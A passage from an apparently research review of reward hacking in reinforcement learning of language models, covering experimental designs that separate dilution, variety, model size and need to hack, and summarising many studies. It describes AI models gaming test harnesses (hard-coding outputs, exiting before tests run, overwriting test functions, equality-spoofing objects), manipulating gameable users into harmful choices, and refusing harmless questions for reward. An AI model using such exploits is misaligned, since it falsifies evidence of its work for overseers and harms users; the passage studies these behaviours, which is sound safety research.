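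There are three main ways to handle this, and they answer different questions.

If total updates stay at 1,000, as in the example, the comparison measures the combined effect of more variety and less practice at hacking. That may be enough for a developer with a fixed budget who wants to know whether the larger mix gives a safer model. But it doesn't show which of the two changes caused the benefit, and the benefit could disappear if the developer later trained for longer.

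The experimenter can instead keep hackable updates at 500. If training still treats all 200 environments equally, this takes 10,000 updates in total. A fall in hacking can then no longer be due to less practice on hackable environments, but the model also gets 9,500 clean updates instead of 500, so the cause could be either the variety or the amount of clean training. A version that needs less compute keeps the total at 1,000 updates and samples the hackable environments more often, so that they still get 500. The other 500 are spread over 190 clean environments instead of the 10 in the small mix, so only the variety of the clean environments changes.

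The last option is to replace the new clean environments with duplicates. The experimenter fills the 190 clean places with 19 copies of each of the original 10, preferably with new random seeds, as in the placebo sweep of Bowei He and colleagues. The hackable environments again receive 50 of the 1,000 updates, but the model trains on no new kind of clean environment. Comparing this run with the one that used 190 different clean environments shows the effect of variety at equal dilution, and comparing it with the small mix shows the effect of dilution alone.

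Together, these runs form a complete table, each with 1,000 updates and the same 10 hackable environments:

| | 500 hackable updates | 50 hackable updates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 different clean environments | Original small mix | Clean environments duplicated |
| 190 different clean environments | Hackable environments sampled more often | Clean environments simply added |

Simply adding environments compares the top left cell with the bottom right, which changes both factors at once. Suppose the model hacks in 40% of test cases after training on the small mix and in 12% after training on the large one. If the run with duplicates gives 15%, dilution accounts for 25 of the 28 points and variety for 3. If it gives 38%, dilution accounts for 2 points and variety for 26. The bottom left cell is useful because variety might matter more when the model gets a lot of practice at hacking.

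Saved checkpoints allow a rough check without extra training. The small mix reaches 50 hackable updates after only 100 updates in total. If that early checkpoint also rarely hacks, dilution may be enough to explain the low rate in the large mix. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the duplicates, because the early checkpoint has also had far fewer clean updates than the model trained on the large mix.

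Dilution may not reduce hacking proportionally. If a model typically needs 100 hackable updates before it finds a hack that works, a run with 50 will show almost no hacking and a run with 500 may show a great deal. An experimenter who tried only these two mixes could conclude that dilution prevents hacking when it only delays it. Testing several intermediate shares of hackable environments, and training long enough for the hacking rates to level off, would make that error less likely.

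### What language-model studies have varied so far

Few published studies of language models vary the environments and measure a safety outcome, and the closest ones don't vary the share of hackable environments in steps. Khalifa and colleagues traced hacking to a few contaminated examples, but those examples were in the fine-tuning data rather than an RL environment.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) covers the two extremes, with loopholes in every problem or in none. Its coding environment has 103 problems with deliberately wrong tests, which a model can pass by ending the program before any test runs or by hard-coding the expected outputs. The researchers also trained control models in a version with every loophole closed, and ran four or five training runs per condition. Closing loopholes in the existing problems avoids dilution because the number of problems doesn't change. Researchers could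 use the same method for a graded experiment by closing the loopholes in a random 10, 50 or 90% of the problems. The repaired problems would need correct tests. Otherwise a model couldn't pass them either honestly or by hacking, and they would give no training signal.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) mixed hackable and clean cases within each environment. The models advised simulated users and were rewarded for user satisfaction. Half the users were gameable, meaning they preferred responses that would harm them in the long run, such as encouragement to start smoking. The others gave feedback close to the true reward. The researchers scored the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 10 and used the gap between the two groups as their measure. The gap would be large if a model had learned to pick out vulnerable users, and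 small if it had become worse towards everyone.

One study trained 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three environments, with three seeds each. When the model acted as a life coach for users with personal problems, larger models exploited gameable users less (the rank correlation between size and the gap was −0.84). Larger models exploited them more when the model was a general assistant giving advice about risky actions (+0.81) and when it answered questions about politics (+0.72). The models, the algorithm and the share of gameable users (one half) were the same throughout, so the design of the environment reversed the effect of size. Further experiments traced the reversal to features such as the role given to the model and whether the prompt described the user as vulnerable or left the model to infer it. Testing only the life-coach environment would have suggested that scale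 makes models safer. Because the share of gameable users never changed, the results don't show the effect of dilution.

An earlier study by Williams and colleagues (2025), whose environments Eshuijs and colleagues built on, provides some evidence on that. It found that harmful behaviour emerged reliably even when only a small number of users were gameable, because the models learned to target them. This differs from CoinRun, where a small minority of levels with a misplaced coin was enough to correct the agent. Running to the end fails on those levels, but manipulating vulnerable users still works when the model treats ordinary users well. If the model can tell the two groups apart, it can keep both habits.

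The training algorithm may also have concentrated the rare cases. Williams and colleagues collected 160 responses at a time, one per prompt, and trained on only the 10 best-scoring and 10 worst-scoring. If 5% of the users were gameable, 8 of the 160 responses would come from conversations with them. If manipulation earned the highest scores, those 8 could fill most of the top 10 places. GRPO compares rollouts within each prompt, so gameable users who make up 5% of the prompts also make up about 5% of the comparisons. The same share of gameable users could therefore be much more diluted under GRPO, and a finding that few of them are enough to produce manipulation may not carry over.

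*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) varies the kind of environment and measures how many loopholes the model finds in systems of rules. The environments are historical regulations, in which several loopholes can interact, and synthetic and fictional rules with planted loopholes. RL directly on the synthetic or fictional rules recovered about 52% of the loopholes in each. A model trained only on the historical rules did better on both, by more than 15 percentage points at its best checkpoint, so practice at exploiting one kind of environment carried over to others. However, choosing the best of several checkpoints inflates the result for historical training, and direct RL was a weak baseline on the fictional rules, where sampling many answers and keeping the best recovered about 61%. The experiment also compares different kinds of environment without testing whether training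 on more kinds would have the same effect.

Another experiment still to be done would vary the number of different hacks across 64 hackable environments. All 64 could share a single hack in one run, 8 hacks could be spread across them in another, and each environment could have its own hack in a third. The number of hackable updates would be the same in all three runs, and the final test would use loopholes that appear in none of them. Researchers disagree about whether more varied hacks lead to broader misalignment, and this experiment would test that directly.

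The experiment could draw on *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), which contains 331 hackable environments from popular benchmarks for agents that work in a terminal, with 3,632 recorded hacks. The exploits are specific to each task, so a model can't rely on one flaw in the shared testing software. However, three frontier models produced these hacks, which range from faking a program's output to replacing system files, and a smaller model might find only the easy ones. A run with 64 available hacks could then contain only a handful that the model ever learns, and the experiment would understate the effect of variety.

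## Changing the model while the environments stay the same

An experimenter can also fix the environments and train models of several sizes in them. The tasks, the checker, the algorithm and the number of updates and rollouts stay the same. β_N is then the only slope left to estimate in the regression. The models usually come from one published family and share an architecture and much of their pretraining. Their post-training may differ, though, as K2-Horizon's did.

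A size sweep of this kind can look for a capability threshold, a level of ability below which a model practically never finds or carries out a given hack. "Practically never" needs a number, such as fewer than 1% of rollouts at the end of training. The sweep can reveal a threshold only if the larger models are also more able. The threshold can differ between hacks, because ending a program early takes less skill than rewriting a test framework. If the hack rate climbs steadily from 10% at the smallest size to 60% at the largest, there is no threshold in the range tested.

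### Faulty rewards and larger networks

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran early sweeps of this kind in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for these environments. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured the wrong quantity, and one measured the right quantity on only part of the road. They trained small networks from scratch on each proxy, varied the parameter count by two to four orders of magnitude, and scored the results with the true reward.

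In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, it fell abruptly because the larger networks switched to a different strategy. Pan and colleagues call these sudden changes phase transitions.

In the clearest example, the network controls a car merging onto a highway full of human-driven cars. The true objective is a short average commute, but the proxy is a high average speed. Smaller networks merge, which slows the other cars slightly, while larger ones stop the car on the ramp and never merge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 cars travel at 30 metres per second and that merging slows all 21 cars to 27. If the merging car stops instead, the average speed is 20 × 30 / 21, or about 28.6. Stopping therefore scores higher on the proxy, even though one car's passengers never arrive. Stopping a car is easy, so the smaller networks probably could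 have carried out this strategy but did not find it.

For insulin dosing, the true reward fell as networks grew, without any abrupt change. Larger networks protected the patient's health better but used more insulin, which cost the patient more. In Riverraid, however, the true reward rose with network size under a proxy that rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and usually scored more points in the actual game.

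Pan and colleagues warn that parameter count is only one proxy for capability. To check this, they kept a traffic network the same size and let it control acceleration more finely. The proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell, so greater capability made the outcome worse even without more parameters. Their networks were also small enough that they could train many of them. For each of five of the faulty rewards, they published 10 to 23 networks, a much denser sweep than is usually practical with language models.

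### A flawed test harness at three sizes

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, by Beigi, Jin and Huang, reports the most direct evidence of a size threshold in language models. They trained models on 3,200 competitive programming problems from CodeContests. The model sees only the problem statement, and its proxy reward is the share of tests its program passes in an incomplete harness. The harness has three known exploits. A program can return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit before the tests can fail, or add a configuration file that interferes with the test framework. A complete harness measures the true reward. A solution is a hack if it scores at least 0.8 on the incomplete harness and less than 0.1 on the complete one.

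The size sweep used models from the Qwen2.5 family, with the same environment, reward and training budget throughout:

| Parameters | Hack rate after training | Probe score after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 7 billion | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| 14 billion | 0.65 | 0.78 |

The probe score measures how well a model understands the gap between the checker and the task. The researchers show the model a fixed set of hacks and ask, for each one, whether the program solves the problem, whether a limited test harness would accept it, and how it could pass the harness while failing the task. Two other language models grade every answer from 0 to 5. The probe score is the share of hacks for which all three answers get at least 4. Because the hacks are fixed, the score doesn't depend on which exploits the model has come across.

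In the 14-billion-parameter model, these three abilities passed the researchers' cut-off one after another: judging correctness at about step 27 of training, predicting the checker at about step 47, and explaining the exploit at about step 103. Sustained hacking, meaning a hack rate of at least 25% at two evaluations in a row, began only at about step 164. When the researchers removed the internal activity associated with the three abilities, the hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, and accuracy on ordinary coding only from 0.61 to 0.59.

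This suggests that a threshold could arise because a model has to understand the checker before it can exploit it, and the smallest model never does. But the smallest model's low probe score has another possible explanation. Training on successful hacks may itself teach a model about the checker, so a model that rarely hacked successfully would score low on the probe even if it had the capacity to learn.

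The paper lists a model with 32 billion parameters in its setup but reports no result for it, so we can't tell whether hacking keeps rising, levels off or falls above 14 billion parameters. It also doesn't give the number of random seeds for any model size, although it mentions averaging over runs in the main experiment.

The models in the table may differ in instruction tuning as well as size. The 7-billion-parameter model's probe score of 0.62 matches the paper's figure for the base model, which was not instruction-tuned, while the 14-billion-parameter model was. The instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.74. If the table does use the base model, the rise in probe score between the two sizes would be 0.04 instead of 0.16 when both models are instruction-tuned. The smaller instruction-tuned model also had a hack rate above 0.48, so the rise in hacking was probably smaller than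 the table suggests.

Model family made little difference in this environment. Base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, OLMo and Llama 3 families all ended with hack rates between 0.45 and 0.50.

### Four pairs of models on the number puzzles

Khalifa and colleagues found a much less orderly pattern on their number puzzles. Their eight models form four pairs, each with a smaller and a larger model from the same release or closely related ones. The table gives hack rates after RL alone. For the six models that did not learn to hack that way, it also gives the rates after the contaminated fine-tuning followed by RL.

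| Pair | Smaller, RL alone | Larger, RL alone | Smaller, fine-tuned first | Larger, fine-tuned first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (3 and 7 billion) | About 60% | Did not learn to hack | Already hacked | Over 96% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (3 and 7 billion) | Did not learn to hack | Learned to hack | No sustained hacking | Already hacked |
| Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion) | Did not learn to hack | Did not learn to hack | Under 20% | 80–90% at its peak in training |
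| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) and 3.1 (8 billion) | Did not learn to hack | Did not learn to hack | Under 20% | Near zero |

Under RL alone, the smaller Qwen2.5 model hacked and the larger one did not, while in the Coder pair only the larger one hacked, so no single size threshold fits both pairs. After fine-tuning, the Qwen3 results would fit a threshold between 4 and 8 billion parameters, but in the Llama pair only the smaller model hacked. Beigi and colleagues also trained the larger Llama model, and in their environment its instruction-tuned version reached a hack rate of 0.48. It evidently has enough parameters to learn to hack, so something else must have prevented it from hacking on the puzzles.

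Training method also confounds the comparison by size after fine-tuning. Khalifa and colleagues updated every parameter in the models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, but trained those with 7 or 8 billion using LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Either size or training method could therefore explain why the larger Qwen models hacked more.

The models also hacked in different ways. When the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model hacked, it always changed the target number to one it could reach. The 7-billion-parameter model, whose fine-tuning data included hacks, nearly always rewrote the test. These hacks could have different capability thresholds, which would not be visible in a single hack rate.

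Khalifa and colleagues then tested whether the small models had resisted hacking only because their training data contained too few hacks. They built fine-tuning sets of 2,000 examples each, with 5, 10 or 20% hacks and the rest honest solutions. They fine-tuned three 3-billion-parameter models on each set and then applied RL. In all three models, hacking began earlier with 10 or 20% hacks than with 5%. The Llama model reached a hack rate of about 80% with every set. After the 5% set, Qwen2.5 levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder at about 40%. After the other two sets, both levelled off at 45–52%.

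The Llama result is hard to reconcile with a size threshold, because the same model had hacked less than 20% of the time after the original fine-tuning. The original set contained about 187 hacks (1.2% of 15,600 examples). The 5% set contained only 100, but they made up a larger share of the data. The original set also contained about 15,400 honest solutions (compared with 1,900 in the 5% set), so training on it may have made the model better at solving the puzzles and reduced the benefit of cheating.

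The Qwen2.5 result supports the same conclusion. Under RL alone, the model hacked about 60% of the time, but after fine-tuning on the 5% set it levelled off at about 19%. Fine-tuning on a dataset that contained hacks seems to have reduced hacking, perhaps because most of its examples taught the model to solve the puzzles properly.

So parameter count does not by itself set the threshold. Beigi and colleagues give reasonable evidence that one small model rarely hacks in one environment, after one kind of earlier training. A model twice that size hacked readily on the puzzles, and a model five times that size did not. Each hack may still require a minimum level of ability, but these results make parameter count a poor guide to whether a model has reached it. A laboratory should not assume that a model is safe from reward hacking because it has fewer than 7 billion parameters.

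### Hacks that take little skill

In other environments, hacking stays level or falls as models grow. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained four Qwen3-VL models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. A stronger model judged which answers were hacks, such as needless refusals and stock phrases. With the same questions and the same faulty reward, the hack rate was 42.6% at 2 billion parameters, 33.2% at 4 billion, 19.1% at 8 billion and 18.3% at 32 billion. The test had only 320 questions, so the last two figures are too close to tell apart.

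The reward itself suggests why hacking fell. For a risky question, refusing earns +3 and answering earns −3. For a harmless question, answering earns +1.5 and refusing earns −1.5. If a model gives a question probability p of being risky, its expected reward for refusing is

3p − 1.5(1 − p) = 4.5p − 1.5

and its expected reward for answering is the negative of that. Refusing is therefore the better choice whenever p is above 1/3. A model that can't tell which questions are risky should refuse many harmless ones, while a model that can tell has much less reason to. Refusing takes almost no skill, so even the smallest model can carry out this hack, and greater ability mainly removes the need for it.

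The trend with size also depended on the training algorithm. In a separate stress test, Yao and colleagues gave a large reward for one exact refusal sentence and trained models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The hack rate stayed between 48 and 53% at every size with GRPO, and at 67–68% with RLOO, a related algorithm. With a third algorithm, DAPO, it fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 48.5% at 4 billion and 45.5% at 8 billion. An experimenter who used only DAPO would have concluded that size protects against this hack, even though size had almost no effect with GRPO or RLOO.

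*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also found almost no effect of model size on medical questions. At each model size (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), the share of new credits that the reference panel rejected rose from about 39% to about 64%. Across the study's main runs, the most common error was crediting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. Partial answers are easier to give than complete ones, so if this hack has a capability threshold, it is probably below 7 billion parameters.

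### Whether three or four sizes can show a threshold

The three hack rates from Beigi and colleagues lie almost on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of model size. The rate rose by 0.40 between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, or 0.18 for each of about 2.2 doublings, and by 0.17 in the one doubling from 7 to 14 billion. A threshold should appear as a flat stretch near zero followed by a rise. The three rates don't have this shape, and a steady rise explains them as well as a threshold does.

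The line would reach zero at about 1.1 billion parameters, so the curve has to flatten near there, but the sweep has no model small enough to show this. It is also unclear whether the smallest model's rate of 0.08 counts as "practically never". Some of that rate may be background, since a 14-billion-parameter model that the researchers switched to random rewards still produced hack-like solutions 4–7% of the time.

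If there is a threshold, these data show only that it lies between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Three more models, at about 2.2, 3.2 and 4.8 billion, would narrow that range to a factor of about 1.5. Published families rarely have so many sizes, but Qwen2.5-Coder includes the 3-billion-parameter model that Khalifa and colleagues trained. Adding it would have roughly halved the gap.

Deng and colleagues offer a way to choose which model sizes to train with fewer training runs. Their simulator, SimHack, learns from a few completed runs how hacking develops on each prompt, then predicts when hacking would become dominant under other settings, including other model sizes. It was useful for ranking training recipes by how soon they would lead to hacking. However, it learned from models of only two sizes, too few to test whether it would detect a threshold.

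Testing more model sizes would not be enough if each size had only one run. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models from hundreds of random seeds to add long numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than any in the training data. At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that learned the general method and one that failed. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher with one run per size would probably have seen that jump and concluded that smaller models could not learn the method, even though some of them had.

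These experiments did not use RL, but the same problem could easily arise with reward hacking. Suppose a small model learns to hack in 30% of runs and a large one in 80%. If an experimenter trains each model once, the chance that only the large model hacks is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. That result would look like a threshold between the two sizes, even though the small model often learns to hack too. If both models had a 50% chance of learning to hack, the same result would still occur in a quarter of experiments.

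Zhao and colleagues distinguish the smallest model size at which any run succeeds from the size at which most runs do. A capability threshold is closer to the first, and finding it takes many runs of the small model. If none of 10 runs learns to hack, the true chance per run could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). After a single run without hacking, it could be as high as 95%.

### How a metric can create a threshold

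Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a model of size N gets each symbol right with probability p(N), and an answer counts only when all L symbols are right, then (assuming independent errors)

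accuracy(N) ≈ p(N)^L

For a five-digit answer, raising a model's accuracy on each digit from 60% to 90% raises its accuracy on the whole answer from 8% to 59%. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the apparent jump in the arithmetic of GPT-3 models became a smooth improvement. Small test sets also made models that rarely succeeded look completely incapable. Similarly, a model that hacks in 0.3% of its attempts has a 74% chance of showing no hacks in 100 rollouts.

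The probe score of Beigi and colleagues is all-or-nothing in this way, because a hack counts only if all three answers score at least 4. If the three answers were independent and equally likely to succeed, the reported scores of 0.10, 0.62 and 0.78 would correspond to success rates of 46, 85 and 92% on each question. The smallest model would then be much weaker than the others, but would still answer nearly half the questions about the checker well. The answers are correlated, so the distortion is probably smaller than this. Publishing the average grade for each question at each model size would show how much of the jump remains.

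Requiring several correct answers can also move an apparent threshold to a larger model size. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) considers a test with k parts, where the error on each part shrinks with scale λ as λ^(−α). When errors are small, the chance of at least one error is about k times the chance for a single part, so the model needs about k^(1/α) times the scale to reach the same score as on a one-part test. With three parts and α = 0.5, it needs about nine times the scale.

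Some thresholds remain even when the metric is continuous. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on two multiple-choice exams by the probability they gave to the correct answer, which can change smoothly. Performance still began to improve only when the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell below a certain level. Models of different sizes can reach the same loss with different amounts of training, so this is evidence for a threshold in capability rather than in size. Zhao and colleagues also still found two separate groups of runs when they replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure of error.

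Reward hacking has one more source of sharp thresholds, because the all-or-nothing score is also the training signal. On the number puzzles, a rollout that almost succeeds in rewriting the test gets the same failing score as one that never tries. Suppose a small model's exploits work in 0.1% of attempts and a larger model's in 5%. The larger model gets far more reward for hacking, and after training it might hack nearly every time while the small one still hardly ever does. Changing the metric afterwards would not remove this difference, because the trained models themselves behave differently.

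An experimenter could test whether RL created the jump by measuring, before training, the probability that each model assigns to a fixed, working exploit. If this probability rises smoothly with size but the final hack rate jumps, training probably turned a gradual difference into a sharp one. The training runs would still be necessary, because Deng and colleagues found that the initial hacking rate alone does not reliably predict when hacking will take over.

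## Telling inability from a missed discovery or an easier task

The smallest model in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* rarely hacked after training, while models with 7 and 14 billion parameters often did. The smallest model may have been unable to carry out the hacks. Or it may have been able to, but never tried a hack in training, earned enough reward honestly, or recognized the hack and declined to use it. If it lacked the ability, small models are of little use for studying that hack. If it never tried the hack, it might discover it in a longer run. If it earned enough reward honestly, it might hack on harder tasks.

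| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't carry out the hack | Describe the hack in full and ask the model to use it | Its attempts still fail |
| The model never tried the hack | Describe the hack, or train with many more rollouts | Hacking appears, and the gap between sizes closes |
| The model had no need of the hack | Make the tasks harder, or limit the reward for honest solutions | Hacking appears |
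| The model declined | Permit the hack or ask for it | The model hacks readily |

### Hacks that never come up in training

Training can reinforce a hack only if some rollout contains a working version of it. Let p be the probability that a rollout does. It is the product of two rates: how often the model attempts the hack, and how often an attempt works. If p is the same for every rollout and the rollouts are independent, the probability that n of them include at least one working hack is

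P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A run of 1,000 updates with 256 rollouts each has n = 256,000. The chance of discovery is about 23% if p = 0.000001 and about 92% if p = 0.00001. The table also covers a shorter run and a longer one.

| p | 25,600 rollouts | 256,000 rollouts | 2,560,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 0.3% | 3% | 23% |
| 0.000001 | 3% | 23% | 92% |
| 0.00001 | 23% | 92% | nearly 100% |
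| 0.0001 | 92% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Suppose four models, from smallest to largest, have the four values of p in the table, so each is ten times as likely as the last to produce a working hack in any one rollout. That is a steady improvement, but after 256,000 rollouts their chances of having found the hack are 3%, 23%, 92% and nearly 100%. An experimenter with one run per size would probably see hacking in the two larger models but not in the two smaller ones, and could easily report a capability threshold between them.

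Ten times as many rollouts would move this jump to the next smaller model, but a true capability threshold would stay where it was, because more attempts don't help a model that can't succeed. Small models take little compute to train, so extending their runs is often a practical check.

Real rollouts are not independent, because the model changes as it trains. If it settles early into honest solutions, later rollouts may add almost nothing to the chance of discovery. Runs can also differ in p. If p is 0.0001 in one run out of ten and zero in the others, the average is still 0.00001, but only about 10% of runs with 256,000 rollouts will find the hack, far below the 92% the formula gives.

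A hack that the model finds once may also fail to take hold, because one rewarded rollout changes the model only slightly. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using AI judges that sometimes accepted an empty phrase such as "Thought process:" as a correct answer. In one run from a model with no special preparation, 5 of 76,800 responses were exploits. The formula gives a 99% chance of at least one exploit at that rate, but hacking never took hold. In the main runs where it did, the model had first been rewarded for between 234 and 804 exploits.

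The study therefore predicts hacking from exposure, its term for the expected number of rewarded exploits per update at the start of training. Exposure depends on how often the model produces an exploit and how often the judge accepts it. In each of the 12 main runs where hacking took hold, the first exploit to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. In only 6 of those runs was it also the one the judge accepted most often. A flaw in the checker that a small model rarely triggers may matter less than a minor flaw that its usual outputs trigger.

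### Supplying the knowledge

An experimenter can separate a missed discovery from inability by telling every model about the hack and repeating the size sweep. Suppose a small model hacks in 2% of rollouts and a large one in 60%, and the rates rise to 55% and 65% when both models get the hint. The gap has shrunk from 58 points to 10, so most of it came from discovery. If the small model stays at 2% and its rollouts contain many failed attempts, inability is the more likely explanation.

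A hint can also give away too much. If the prompt contains working exploit code, a model can copy code it could not have written. Using several hints is better: one that names the flaw, one that explains how to exploit it, and one that includes the code. If the gap closes only with the code, that is evidence that the small model lacks the skill.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* ran a similar test on finished models. It hid a file with the answer to a Wordle game in a simulated file system. At the lowest level of concealment, the prompt told the model where the file was. At the next, the file was in the model's home directory, but the model had to list the directory to see it. At the highest, the file was encrypted and the key was in a separate folder. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 hacked every time when the prompt gave the location and never at any other level. Listing a directory takes almost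 no skill, so inability can't explain why neither model hacked at the second level. The models probably didn't look for the file, although they may also have treated reading a file that the prompt mentioned as more acceptable than searching for one.

The researchers gave each model only 30 attempts at each level. A model that finds the file in 1% of attempts would probably not hack in any of those 30, but it would have a 92% chance of hacking at least once in a single training update of 256 rollouts.

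A model that knows about a hack may still not try it. The GPT-OSS models in the study by Golechha and colleagues learned to hack when the prompt described the hacks, but not when they had learned about them only from synthetic documents. The experimenter should therefore measure how often the model attempts the hack after supplying the knowledge and before RL begins. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* raised this rate directly by putting the exploits into the fine-tuning data. Hacking then took hold in 12 of the 33 main runs with this preparation. With hard problems and the judge that was easiest to fool, the model learned to hack in all three prepared runs and in none of the three control runs without the preparation.

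Failed attempts are worth recording too. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models on programming problems and let them overwrite the function that runs the tests. Many rollouts did so from the first step, but most of these attempts failed because the models wrote new tests that their own programs couldn't pass. After about 10 steps, the models began solving the problems honestly. From about step 25, they went back to overwriting the function, this time with print statements that always pass. This happened with all five random seeds for both models. An experimenter who stopped at step 20 and counted only successful hacks would have concluded that the models couldn't or wouldn't hack.

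### Identical tasks, unequal difficulty

The same tasks can be harder for one model than for another. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight hacks successfully. If the other seven all fail, the average reward is 1/8 and the hack's advantage is 0.875. If six of the other seven solve the problem honestly, the average is 7/8 and the hack's advantage is only 0.125. The first group is more typical of a weak model and the second of a strong one, so training reinforces the same hack seven times as strongly in the weak model.

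A larger model may therefore be better at hacking but have less need to hack. The hack rate could rise with size, fall with size, or peak at an intermediate size, depending on which effect is stronger.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* isolates need by keeping the model the same. Before training, the model attempted each problem eight times. Problems it solved once or twice went into a hard pool, and those it solved five to seven times went into an easy pool. The paper compares 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the pool. In 7 pairs, hacking took hold only in the run on hard problems, and in no pair did it take hold only in the run on easy problems. The judges accepted exploits equally often in both pools, but the advantage for an accepted exploit was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems.

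Which of two models looks safer can depend on whether they need to hack to succeed on the training problems. Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini, which has about 4 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-3B, which has about 3 billion. After training on medium and hard problems, Phi-4-mini looked less safe, hacking in 99.9% of test cases compared with Llama's 78.9%. After training on easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini looked safer because it kept solving problems honestly, while Llama, which solved fewer of them, still turned to hacking.

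Changing the problems changes more than their difficulty, so Wu and Tang also limited the reward for honest work directly. They capped the number of correct solutions that could contribute to each 256-rollout update at 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10. At the lowest cap, honest solutions could make up at most 4% of the rollouts. As they lowered the cap, the honest phase became shorter and successful hacking began earlier in both models. Their uncapped comparison was the run on easy and medium problems, so Phi-4-mini's honesty there seems to have depended on ample reward for honest solutions.

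The cap is a clean test of need because the model, the problems and the hack stay the same. But it also slows honest learning, so a model under a tight cap may stay worse at the task for longer. The two models come from different families and are close in size, so the experiment provides little evidence about scale itself. Wu and Tang did train two sizes of Qwen3 on the medium and hard problems, and both hacked at similar rates (79.0% at 4 billion parameters and 75.2% at 8 billion).

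### Benchmarks where stronger models hack less

Several benchmarks of finished models also show the effect of need. They are weaker evidence about scale because, as *EvalSafetyGap* points out, hack rates from different models don't separate scale from training, prompting or architecture.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* avoids this problem by comparing each model with itself at different difficulty levels. It made three games harder in five steps, cutting the guesses in Wordle from 6 to 2, raising the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi from 3 to 7, and increasing the random moves used to shuffle a sliding puzzle from 5 to 50. The same kinds of hack were available throughout. For most of the five models, hacking rose steadily as the games got harder.

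The study also compared 12 models on 21 games. Gemma 4 31B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had nearly the same average hack rate (9.0% and 9.5%). But in games without hacking, Gemma had the lowest win rate of the 12 (39.6%) and Claude the highest (58.3%). Gemma may have missed hacks that Claude could have found but didn't need, although we can't confirm this from the hack rates alone.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems, along with test files they could read and edit. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, those that solved more problems hacked less. Across all developers, hacking showed no significant trend over time. The researchers warn that the problem set was fixed, so newer models may have stopped hacking on these problems while still hacking on harder ones.

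This warning is more credible because of nine problems whose tests reject some valid answers or contain mistakes, so that even a correct program can fail. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5, hard-coded test answers on 4 of these 9 problems but on only 1 of the 145 ordinary ones, so its low rate on the ordinary problems can't have been due to inability. Nine problems are too few to estimate a precise rate, but the difference is very large.

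*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) also reports less hacking by stronger models, but its measure partly reflects inability. The benchmark has 30 large programming tasks, such as building a database or a C compiler. The agent sees tests of individual features, while hidden tests combine those features. The reward hacking gap is the difference between the two pass rates. Nearly all models did well on the visible tests, but weaker models failed more of the hidden ones.

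The most blatant case was a C compiler that consisted of a 2,900-line table of stored outputs and passed 97% of the visible tests but none of the hidden ones. Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent had built each feature separately and the features didn't work together, as in a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. An honest but weak programmer could produce the same gap between visible and hidden scores. A small model can therefore look less safe on this benchmark because it is less capable, whereas it looks safer for the same reason when the hack itself is difficult.

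The researchers also showed the agents tests that combine features. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 percentage points to 9, so the agents apparently could combine the features but hadn't seen tests that required it. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely changed on several others. On those tasks, the agents probably couldn't get the features to work together even with the added tests.

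### Matching tasks by success rate

An experimenter can make the need to hack more equal across models by matching the problems to each model's ability. Every model first attempts a large pool of problems several times, with the loopholes closed so that hacks don't count as solutions. The experimenter then gives each model only the problems that it solved in, say, 10 to 30% of attempts. If the larger model hacks less than the small one on shared problems but just as much on matched problems, need explains the difference. Any gap that remains on the matched problems must have another cause.

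Eight attempts per problem give only a rough match. A problem that a model solves once in eight attempts could easily have a true success rate of 2% or 30%, so the experimenter should measure the chosen problems again with fresh attempts. The match also worsens during training if the larger model improves faster. Reporting each model's honest success rate next to its hack rate throughout the run would at least show when this happens.

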